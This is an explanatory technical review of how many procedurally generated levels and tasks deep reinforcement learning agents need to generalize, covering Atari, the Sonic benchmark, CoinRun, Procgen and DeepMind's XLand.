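# How much environment variety general skill requires: evidence from deep reinforcement learning agents trained on procedurally generated tasks

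## How agents are tested on levels they have never seen

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game's screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a button. The game returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that records success. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and an agent's score is usually its total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes.

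By the late 2010s, agents could play many video games about as well as people, but researchers were much less sure whether those agents could play anything except the exact games they had trained on. Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers investigated this by writing programs that generate many levels, training agents on some of the levels, and testing them on others.

### Why Atari scores could not show skill

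The standard test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, which gives learning programs access to dozens of Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explained in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent could reach a high score this way by storing one good sequence of button presses and replaying it without looking at the screen. This worked because the console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same outcome.

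Some of the same researchers had built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened in past episodes, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. With this change, the Brute's average score in the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, the best-known deep learning agent of the period, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

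DQN was doing more than replaying keystrokes, but surviving small disturbances is weak evidence of skill, because the agent still meets nearly the same screens in every episode. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and ran an experiment that imitated the Atari set-up. They trained agents on Procgen, their suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels, presenting the levels in a fixed order and moving an agent to the next level only if it completed the current one. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers picked the levels at random instead, they found that the same agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and they called the training scores "an illusion of meaningful progress".

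Other branches of machine learning guarded against this by testing on new data, such as photographs that an image-labeling network never saw in training. OpenAI's blog post *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likened the usual practice with game-playing agents to testing on the training set. Whiteson and colleagues had warned of the problem in 2011 and proposed training and testing on several environments drawn from a distribution. Some game-playing competitions also scored entries on levels that the entrants could not see. In 2013, the Atari platform's creators divided their games into training and test games, but they used the division only to choose settings such as the learning rate. The agent still learned each test game by playing it.

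### The Sonic benchmark

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), from OpenAI, was the first large attempt to change the practice. It took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held back 11 for testing. Most of the objects and textures in the test levels also appeared in the training levels, but the layouts were new. An agent earned reward as it moved towards the right-hand end of the level, for a total of 9,000 points if it got there, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

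Agents could train on the other 47 levels for as long as the researchers liked. They then got one million timesteps of practice on each test level, about eighteen hours of play at normal speed. The final score was an average over all of that practice, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same performance later.

| Player | Average score on the 11 test levels |
|---|---|
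| People, after two hours on the training levels | 7,438 |
| PPO, trained first on the 47 levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow, trained first on the 47 levels | 2,969 |
| Rainbow, no earlier training | 2,749 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| PPO, no earlier training | 1,489 |

Earlier training on 47 Sonic levels doubled the score of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on new levels, so something useful did carry over. How much is harder to judge, because Rainbow, another standard algorithm, gained only about 8% from the same training. JERK, which runs right, jumps, and replays its best attempts, beat a PPO agent with no earlier training. More discouragingly, scores before any practice on the test levels hardly rose after the first few million timesteps of training, although the training ran to hundreds of millions. Nichol and colleagues also conceded that mastering a Sonic level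 involves some memorisation, so a high score may partly reflect fast memorisation.

The benchmark also could not show whether more levels would have helped, because the three commercial games contain a limited number and drawing another thousand by hand is expensive.

### From a seed to a level

Procedural generation removes that limit. A level is one instance of a game, with its own layout and objects, and a generator is a program that produces levels from random seeds, which are whole numbers. In Maze, the Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese, the program might be given seed 1,234. It feeds the seed into a random-number routine, which returns the same sequence of numbers every time it starts from that seed. The early numbers might set the size of the maze, which can range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, at 11 by 11. The program then starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours,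 goes through the walls in an order that further numbers determine, and removes a wall whenever the cells on either side have no route between them yet. This method, called Kruskal's algorithm, leaves exactly one route between any two cells. More numbers determine where the cheese goes and which artwork the game uses. The program will build this same maze whenever it is given seed 1,234, and will almost certainly build a different one from seed 1,235.

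In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) estimated that their generators for four arcade-style games could each produce about 10<sup>8</sup> different levels at low difficulty and 10<sup>24</sup> at high difficulty. But all levels from one generator share whatever the programmer did not randomise. For example, every level of Maze has one cheese, no locked doors and a mouse that cannot jump.

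### The generalization gap

A generator together with a rule for picking seeds defines a probability distribution over levels. The researcher draws a fixed number of seeds from it, say 500, and the levels they produce are the training set. The agent trains on those and on nothing else. Then it plays held-out levels, which come from seeds that it never met. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the comparison as

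$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where π is the policy, C is a set of levels and R is the policy's average score on that set. For a worked case, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 500 levels of CoinRun, a simple running-and-jumping game. It solved 97.9% of its training levels and 70.5% of the held-out ones, a gap of about 27 percentage points.

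The gap between training and test scores can mislead on its own. An agent that presses buttons at random scores equally badly on both sets of levels, so its gap is zero. If the test levels are easier than the training levels, a small gap is weak evidence that the agent generalizes. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the test score as the main measure and reporting the gap alongside it.

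Generators that accept only a seed limit what an experiment can show. The researcher can change how many levels the agent trains on, but cannot easily change one feature of the levels while holding the rest fixed. The experiment can show that agents trained on 10,000 levels do better on unseen levels than agents trained on 500, but not what the extra 9,500 contributed.

### New levels, new ranges and new games

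Tests on unseen levels vary widely in difficulty. The easiest uses new seeds of the same generator that produced the training levels. A good score on it rules out memorisation of particular levels, but every test level could have appeared in training.

A test can also go outside the training distribution by changing the generator's parameters or the generator itself. Packer, Gao and colleagues did this in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using six simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each problem had a version with fixed physical properties, a second that drew them at random from a range around the usual values, and a third that drew them from more extreme values outside that range. Agents trained on the second version were tested on that same version to measure interpolation and on the third to measure extrapolation. They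 did worse at extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate an intermediate case with friction and gravity. Suppose an agent trains with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has seen only separately. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range.

Human-designed levels can be an even harder test than new levels from the generator. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game *Frogger*, the best agent that Justesen and colleagues trained won 57% of its attempts at new generated levels of the highest difficulty, but none on the five human-designed levels. In Solarfox, another of their games, agents scored about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Performance on human-designed levels depends a lot on how closely the generated levels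 resemble them.

The hardest test is a new game, with different rules, goals or controls. Even a perfect learner may have learned nothing that helps, because two games need not share anything. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the Atari games differ too much for training on one to help much with another. If a single network trains on thirty games and plays them all well, that is not evidence that it can play a thirty-first, since it may have learned thirty separate habits. Justesen and colleagues raised this doubt about IMPALA, a DeepMind system that trained one network on many games at once.

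### What the agent may do when it gets there

Results also depend on how much practice the agent gets on the new level. In zero-shot testing it gets none. Its weights stay fixed and its first attempt is scored. An agent with memory may still adjust within that attempt, for instance by changing how it moves after slipping on the floor in the first few steps.

Fine-tuning means training the agent further on the new level or task, which changes its weights. The Sonic benchmark tested agents this way. A fine-tuned score reflects what the agent learned both before and during the test, so it should be compared with the score of an agent trained from scratch, which starts with random weights and gets the same practice. In the table above, PPO scored 3,128 with earlier training and 1,489 from scratch, and the difference shows how much the earlier training helped.

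In-context adaptation lies between the two. The agent makes several attempts at the new task and improves from one to the next using only its memory, while its weights stay fixed. Packer and colleagues tested an early method of this kind, RL². Its network receives the current state of the game, its last action, the last reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. During training, the agent stays in the same environment for several episodes before moving to another, and its memory carries over between them, so it benefits from using the early episodes to learn how the environment behaves. In their experiments, RL² was difficult to train and did worse than ordinary algorithms with the same resources.

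### Breadth of what?

Researchers who say that an agent needs "broad" or "diverse" training can mean at least four things. Breadth of levels means that the agent trains on many levels with the same goal and rules, such as 100,000 mazes. Breadth of goals means that the agent must do different things, perhaps fetch a ball in one episode and hide from an opponent in the next, even if the room is the same. Breadth of rule sets means that the dynamics, the kinds of goal or the controls change, as they do between Maze and CoinRun. Breadth of domains is wider still. A task is a level together with its goal and any other players, and a domain is a family of tasks with the same kind of observations and actions. Atari games are one domain, and a simulated robot arm is another.

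The number of levels and the number of games or rule sets can vary independently. A generator with 10<sup>24</sup> levels may have a single rule set, and a collection of fifty games may have only one level of each. There is far more evidence about new layouts than about new goals or rules, because moving walls is easier than writing a simulator with adjustable physics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 76% vary the starting state, which includes the layout, while 36% vary the reward, always along with something else, and 35% vary the dynamics.

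### The question and five answers

How fast AI can progress through reinforcement learning depends partly on how much variety, and what kind, agents need in training before their skills work on tasks they have never seen. If each new skill needs its own training environments, progress depends on how quickly people can build them. But if enough variety produces general skill, a limited number of environments could prepare agents for many other tasks.

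Companies are already spending heavily on building these environments. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe them as central to how the leading AI companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. In October 2026 the start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026).

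Five views of the evidence compete:

- A vast space of generated tasks produces general skill, as DeepMind's XLand agents suggest.
- General skill comes from training one network across many domains, the approach behind DeepMind's Gato.
- Breadth helps only within the range that the generator covers.
- Better learning methods reduce the breadth an agent needs.
- Data from human behaviour does the work that people credit to breadth.

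## How many levels agents needed to learn one game

The simplest form of breadth, and the easiest to measure, is more levels of a single game. A researcher trains separate agents on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, then compares their scores on held-out levels. These comparisons give the most exact numbers in the debate about breadth, and each of the five views has to account for them.

### Memorising mazes

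Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues built a grid maze game for *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each maze contains two objects that add a point each, two that subtract a point each, and a key that adds a tenth of a point and ends the episode. An agent loses a point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and a hundredth of a point each time it bumps into a wall. The best possible score is therefore 2.1 in any maze, while an untrained agent usually finishes below zero. The game has three versions: an empty 9-by-9-cell room, a 13-by-13-cell room with eight single blocks, and a room of the same size whose inner walls form tunnels.

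The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of each version. In every case the best agents earned the full 2.1 points on their training levels, but their scores on held-out levels were very different. In the empty room, agents trained on 10 levels averaged −0.1 on new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1.

Zhang and colleagues also watched an agent trained on 10 levels. In a tunnel maze from its training set, it collected the right objects by a nearly perfect route. In a new maze, it picked up one object near its starting point, then walked into walls in the same corner until time ran out. They described what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the agent had stored what to do in each familiar position and could still cope with small disturbances. Sticky actions, which had revealed the Brute's memorization on Atari, therefore did not reveal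 that these agents had memorized their levels. Their scores on the training levels stayed high even when the game repeated a quarter of their actions.

To find out how much an agent could memorise, the researchers reversed the value of each object in each training level with a fixed probability, so that a diamond might add a point in one maze and subtract one in the next. The level's seed determined the reversals, so they were the same each time the agent returned to that level. When the probability is one half, the agent cannot predict an object's value from its kind, so it can get a high training score only by memorising individual levels. The held-out levels kept the normal values. The table gives average scores in the empty room for the three agents with the best training results.

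| Training levels | Normal values: training / held-out | One in five reversed: training / held-out | Half reversed: training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

Agents memorised random values in 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. When one value in five was reversed, increasing the number of training levels from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the training score from 2.0 to 1.6 and raised the held-out score from 1.1 to 1.5. The most likely explanation is that 10,000 levels contained more exceptions than the network could store, so the agent followed the rule that usually held, which also applied in the held-out levels.

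Running out of memory cannot be the full explanation, though. With normal values, agents that trained on 1,000 levels scored 2.0 on new ones, although they had enough capacity to memorise them all. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the fit between the network and the game. An object normally has the same value wherever it lies, and a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the picture. Networks without this feature scored 1.6 on new levels after training on the same 1,000.

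The number of levels agents needed also depended on the kind of maze. In the empty room, 1,000 levels were nearly enough. In the tunnels, which have the same objects and scoring, agents needed more than 1,000 before their training and held-out scores came close to each other.

### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to measure the same thing in an environment closer to a video game than a grid of symbols. They designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms could master it, given enough levels and time. The player's character starts at the far left of the level and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. The level generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.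 The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character.

The researchers made eight training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth, unbounded set that gave the agent a new random level in every episode. All the agents trained with PPO for 256 million timesteps, or roughly 2 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each of them about 20,000 times, an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times, and the agent with the unbounded set played about 2 million levels once each. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and scored the final agents over 10,000 episodes. They ran all of this with both a small network of three convolutional layers, used in earlier work on Atari games, and a deeper network from DeepMind's IMPALA system.

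| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: held-out | Larger network: training | Larger network: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unbounded | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

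The 67% in the top row is less impressive than it looks. The same group later included a significantly harder version of CoinRun in Procgen, and an agent they trained on it with the picture blanked out still got about half of the maximum score. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ, but it suggests that an agent with 100 training levels had learned only a little general skill.

The two networks did equally well on new levels when they had only 100 to learn from, but the larger one did better when both had more. It reached 84.8% with 1,000 levels, while the small one needed 8,000 to reach 84.0%, so in that range using the larger network helped about as much as training on eight times as many levels. The small network never reached 95%, however many levels it trained on. The number of levels a game "requires" depends on both the game and the learner, which is why larger networks,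 regularization and later algorithms matter so much to the view that better learning methods can replace breadth.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in CoinRun. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a different network and trained their main agent for about 2 billion timesteps. Two agents trained on 1,000 levels completed 75% and 73% of unseen levels, two trained on 3,000 completed about 90%, and two trained on 10,000 completed about 97.5%. Training on 100,000 levels raised the score slightly further, to 99.3%. As in the original experiment, scores rose most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels for 100 million steps and found that first-attempt scores on new levels rose with the number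 of training levels. They tested on only 20 levels, so their result is better evidence that more training levels help than of how much they help.

Hilton and colleagues also examined what the networks had learned. As it plays, the network estimates its chance of getting the coin. In an agent trained on 100 levels, this estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end and depended on irrelevant background objects. The agent seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and to be using the scenery to work out where it was. In agents trained on many more levels, the estimate depended on coins, saws and enemies.

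To measure the change, two of the researchers inspected eight internal features of each network and judged whether each consistently picked out a sensible kind of object. About 20% of the features passed in agents trained on 100 levels, 68% in agents trained on 10,000 and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, so Hilton and colleagues called the result illustrative. Still, features that tracked objects became common over roughly the same range of training levels in which scores on held-out levels rose. This is some evidence that the extra levels changed what the agents recognised, rather than only giving them more routes to memorise.

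### Two harder games

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with two games that require an agent to explore and remember. For both games, they used the larger network followed by an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. They trained three agents for each number of training levels.

CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, with 9 more for collecting them all, and the character must often retrace its steps while avoiding monsters. Agents trained for 2 billion timesteps. With 100 levels, they averaged 14.0 points in training and 2.2 on held-out levels. With 6,400 levels, the two scores were 11.7 and 11.4, so the generalization gap had almost disappeared. Adding more levels still raised the held-out score by about a third, to 13.8 with about 100,000 levels and 15.2 with about 400,000.

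RandomMazes drops the agent into a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent has 500 steps to find the goal and sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. Agents needed many more levels to learn this game than CoinRun, although it looks far simpler, since every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. The next table shows the share of held-out levels that agents with the larger network failed in both games as the training set doubled.

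| Training levels | CoinRun: held-out levels failed | RandomMazes: held-out levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 4,000 | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| 8,000 | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| 16,000 | 2.2% | 12.5% |
| 32,000 | not tested | 6.9% |
| 64,000 | not tested | 2.3% |
| 128,000 | not tested | 0.9% |

Suppose an agent counts as having learned a game when it solves 95% of new levels. CoinRun agents passed that mark after training on about 4,000 levels. Maze agents needed between 32,000 and 64,000. Interpolating between those two points on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of about 43,000, roughly ten times the figure for CoinRun.

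The failure rate did not fall steadily as agents trained on more levels. From 1,000 to 16,000 maze levels, each doubling removed about a fifth of the remaining failures, but the next three doublings removed 45%, 67% and 61%. Extending the trend from the first 16,000 levels would have predicted that agents needed about 240,000 levels to reach 95% success, more than five times the number they actually needed. In CoinRun, the rapid drop came earlier. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 levels removed 55% of the failures, and later doublings removed less and less as agents approached the 1.7% failure rate that remained even with unlimited levels. It is therefore risky to use results from a few small training sets to estimate how many levels a new game will need.

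Cobbe and colleagues suggested that RandomMazes needed more levels than CoinRun, despite being plainer, because it requires memory. They also tried smaller observations in the mazes and saw about as much overfitting, so the size of the picture does not explain the difference. In CoinRun, nearly everything the agent needs for its next move is on the screen, and a single level may contain several saws to practise on. In RandomMazes, the goal is often out of sight, and a good choice at a junction depends on which corridors the agent has already tried. The walls of one maze give no clue to where the goal is in another, so the only useful thing to learn for new mazes is how to search. An agent can do well in training for a long time by remembering routes before it needs to learn this.

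Mazes and tunnels both seemed to require more levels because of what the agent had to work out, not how much there was to look at, but nobody isolated this cause. The maze agents also had a memory component, an LSTM, that the CoinRun agents lacked, and Cobbe and colleagues wondered whether LSTMs were well suited to the task. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues still support the explanation, because adding walls to form tunnels raised the number of levels a game needed while its objects and scoring stayed the same. In their blog post on CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues listed the relation between a game's complexity and the number of levels it needs as a question for future research.

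### Sixteen games at once

Three games are a small sample to generalise from, and in Procgen Cobbe and colleagues extended the measurement to sixteen. The suite includes a space shooter, versions of CoinRun and the maze game, and games in which the agent plays a fruit-collecting robot, a fish that eats smaller fish, or a thief who needs coloured keys to open locks. All sixteen games have the same 15 possible actions and the same image size. For each game, the researchers generated training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, trained agents on each set with PPO for 200 million timesteps, and tested them on held-out levels. They used the harder of two difficulty settings and ran each experiment four times.

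Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they began to generalize to new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 to do about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

The amount of variety a new level adds differs between games. In BigFish, the generator varies when and where the other fish appear. In Heist, it builds a maze and places keys and locks so that the agent can still reach the gem. In BossFight, it sets the enemy's health, the number of rounds, the positions of the meteors and the order of the attacks. Ten thousand levels of one game may therefore contain much more that is new to the agent than ten thousand levels of another, so the number of levels is only a rough way to compare games.

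These curves also explain why agents that played Procgen levels in a fixed order learned almost nothing general, even though they looked competent. Every failure sent the agent back to the first level, and agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. They were therefore training on about twenty levels at most, with far more practice on the first few than on the rest, while even 100 levels drawn at random were too few in almost every game.

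A small gap between training and held-out scores in Procgen can be misleading, because agents did badly on both sets of levels in some games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a player that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. After 8 million steps of training on 200 easy levels of Heist, agents scored 2.9 on held-out levels, no better than the random player's 3.2.

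Keshari also found that the testing method could change whether agents appeared to beat random play. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, a digging game, agents scored 5.9 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.6 when they always took the most likely action, while the random player scored 1.2. The published Procgen code uses sampling. Keshari's agents had far less training than those of Cobbe and colleagues, so this example does not overturn the Procgen curves, but held-out scores from different studies may not be comparable.

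### Why training scores rose with more levels

In supervised learning, such as labeling photographs, accuracy on the training set usually falls as the set grows, because the network has more examples to fit. The small network in CoinRun followed this pattern, completing 99% of its training levels when there were 100 and 89% when there were 16,000.

In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, agents trained on more levels scored higher on those same levels, although they had less time for each one. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 points with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, as memorising became harder, then rose to 16.0 with an unbounded set.

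Unlike a network labeling photographs, which receives the right answer with every example, a game-playing agent has to find the reward before it can learn from it. In a maze 25 cells wide, an agent that moves at random will almost never reach the cheese, so it gets no reward to learn from. If its training set also contains mazes 3 cells wide, it will stumble on the cheese in those. It learns to head for cheese and to avoid walking into walls, and the same habits get it through a maze 5 cells wide, then 9, and eventually through some of the large ones. Cobbe and colleagues called this an implicit curriculum, because the agent learns first from the levels it can already solve even though nobody arranged them in order of difficulty. The curriculum works only if what the agent learns in one level helps in another, so it starts to help when the training set is large enough for general habits to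 work better than memorised ones.

They inferred this explanation from the curves and did not test it by, say, removing the easy levels from a large training set. In each of eight games, they also picked one level that was very hard to explore and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million timesteps, the agents had an average score of zero in all eight games. This shows that standard PPO can fail completely on a single level of a game that it learns well when trained on many levels. Because the researchers chose those levels for their difficulty, the result does not show that every small training set blocks learning.

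Besides preventing memorisation, a varied set of training levels helps the agent find any rewards at all. Researchers who use a curriculum to choose training levels are trying to get more of this benefit from the same generator.

### Training time, generators and separate agents

Cobbe and colleagues held training time constant while they varied the number of levels. In Procgen, agents trained for 200 million timesteps, an average of 2 million per level with 100 levels but only 2,000 per level with 100,000. Agents with the most levels may therefore have been limited more by training time than by variety. In CoinRun-Platforms, for example, agents with unlimited levels averaged about 16 points after 2 billion timesteps, but with further training they leveled off at about 20 after roughly 6 billion.

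Training longer on a small set of levels is a poor substitute for training on more levels. Keshari extended the training in Heist to 25 million timesteps, the length that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for the easy setting. The score on the 200 training levels rose to 6.9, about twice the score of random play there, but the score on held-out levels did not change. Zhang and colleagues found that a few agents with small training sets got worse on new mazes as training continued, although most stayed about the same.

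These held-out levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that runs right gets the same score as one that seeks the coin. Other researchers later exposed this weakness by moving the coin. In these experiments, "learning CoinRun" means learning to handle new arrangements of a fixed set of parts. Hilton and colleagues saw signs of this inside their networks, where they found interpretable features only at the scale of whole objects, which the generator rearranges. At the scale of small visual patterns, which hardly vary in CoinRun, the networks seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colours.

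Finally, each agent learned only one of Procgen's sixteen games, starting from random weights. Maze and Heist both use Kruskal's algorithm to lay out their corridors, but no agent could learn to navigate mazes in one game and use that skill in the other. The 10,000 levels that a game might need therefore apply to an agent with no earlier training, and the experiment cannot show whether an agent that had learned one maze game would need fewer levels to learn the other.

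## The view that a vast task space produces general skill: XLand

Agents trained on thousands of CoinRun levels learned to play CoinRun and nothing else, because the goal never changed. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team varied almost everything between tasks, including the goal and the other players. In the post announcing the results, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the team named a lack of training tasks as one of the main reasons agents could not carry their skills over to new games. A program that wrote new tasks automatically would remove that shortage.

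Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, designed XLand's space of tasks to be vast, diverse and smooth. In a vast space, an agent cannot memorise every task. In a diverse space, few narrow tricks work on many tasks, so training should favour behaviour that helps nearly everywhere, such as searching for an object or trying things until one works. In a smooth space, a small change to a task changes its demands only slightly, so an agent can move from tasks it can do to slightly harder ones. The researchers hoped that behaviour learned this way would also work on tasks the agent had never met.

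### How XLand builds a task

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the other players themselves, whom the team calls co-players.

A world, like a CoinRun level, is a complete starting state, in this case of a 3D arena. The generator fills a rectangular grid with ramps and floor tiles of different heights, and each tile it places restricts which tiles can go next to it. Then it scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow, and places up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player from the arena for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

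Goals are built from predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false at any given moment. There are four relations (near, see, on and hold), and they apply to nine objects, two players ("me" and "opponent") and five floor colours, which gives 212 different predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. One of the paper's examples has two options:

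$$g = \big(\text{hold(me, purple sphere)} \wedge \text{near(me, yellow sphere)}\big) \vee \big(\text{near(me, yellow sphere)} \wedge \text{see(me, opponent)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow sphere)}\big)$$

The player earns 1 point for each step at which all the predicates of at least one option are true, so it can earn at most 900 points in an episode. The agent receives a small image from its own viewpoint and a coded version of its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals. It does not see its reward either, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

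This language can describe familiar games briefly. In hide and seek, one player's goal is see(me, opponent) and the other's is not see(opponent, me). The best way to reach a goal also depends on the co-players. If two players both want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere in an open arena, each may do best to run to the nearer one. If the opponent attacks on sight with the removal gadget, it may be better to stay hidden first.

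### How many tasks exist, and how many the agent played

To estimate the number of possible layouts, Stooke and colleagues counted only worlds with a large area in which a player can get from any point to any other and can never leave by accident. In a world of 9 by 9 tiles, they took every other tile in each direction, which leaves a grid of 25. Each tile can have one of six heights, so there are 6<sup>25</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, arrangements. In a random sample of 200,000, about 0.07% connected every tile to every other, and each of those extends to at least one complete world once ramps and floors fill the spaces in between. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> layouts, in line with the paper's figure of more than 10<sup>16</sup>. (The paper describes that figure as already corrected for rotations and reflections. Dividing by eight would bring it down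 to about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which is still enormous.)

The number of games follows from the number of predicates. There are 1,565,620 ways to choose three predicates out of 212. Cubing that number gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> goals with three such options, and squaring the number of goals gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. These totals match the paper's figures of more than 10<sup>18</sup> goals and more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. The calculation counts reorderings of the same options as different goals, but it also leaves out negated predicates, which would add more goals than removing the reorderings would subtract.

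A huge set of games is not necessarily varied. When the researchers picked games at random, they almost never got one in which the players' interests were completely opposed, so they wrote a search procedure that edits a game's goals until it has a chosen mix of competition and cooperation.

The XLand researchers also tested whether small changes to a task changed its properties only slightly. Moving a few tiles had little effect on the lengths of the routes through a world, and small edits to a goal had a limited effect on how often any player would be rewarded. These are properties of the tasks, though, and the best behaviour can still change abruptly. For example, if one ramp is removed, an agent that could have walked to its goal may have to build a way up.

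The agents played only a tiny fraction of the tasks in this space. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That averages 65 episodes per task and totals about 850 years of play. XLand stood out for its breadth of goals, since 4,000 worlds is about as many as the levels CoinRun agents needed and far fewer than RandomMazes agents needed.

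### How training chose the next task

Most tasks in so large a space are useless to a beginner, because it either never earns a reward or earns one by standing still. XLand's training therefore filters its own tasks. The generator proposes one, the agent plays it ten times, and a control player that presses buttons at random also plays it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

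1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task is not too easy.
2. The agent usually beats the random player by some margin, so the task is not too hard.
3. The random player's average score is low, so the reward depends on skill.

Under the paper's example thresholds, a task would pass if the agent never scored above 450 in its ten attempts and beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten, and if the random player averaged less than 5.

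Thresholds that suit a beginner may be wrong for an expert, so the researchers let them evolve through population-based training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. At regular intervals, a program compares their scores on validation tasks that none of them trains on. If one agent is at least as good as another on every measure and clearly better overall, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its network weights and thresholds, then randomly changes some of the copied settings.

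The team ran this process five times and called each run a generation. The best agent of each generation became the teacher for the next. For the first 4 billion steps, training pushed each new agent to copy the teacher's actions (a method called distillation), but only when the new agent was not already earning reward. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, so later generations faced stronger opponents.

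The first two generations had an unusual reward. An ordinary agent that has satisfied its goal has good reason to stand still, and one that cannot see its reward takes a risk whenever it disturbs anything. Stooke and colleagues instead paid these early agents for each change in the state of the goal:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the ordinary reward at step t. An agent with the goal of holding a sphere earns a point each time it picks the sphere up or puts it down. The researchers called this self reward-play. It taught agents to affect the goal in many tasks, but not to keep the goal satisfied, so generations three to five went back to the ordinary reward.

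As the agents improved, the filter selected tasks with stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer alternatives, although nobody had programmed it to favor these features.

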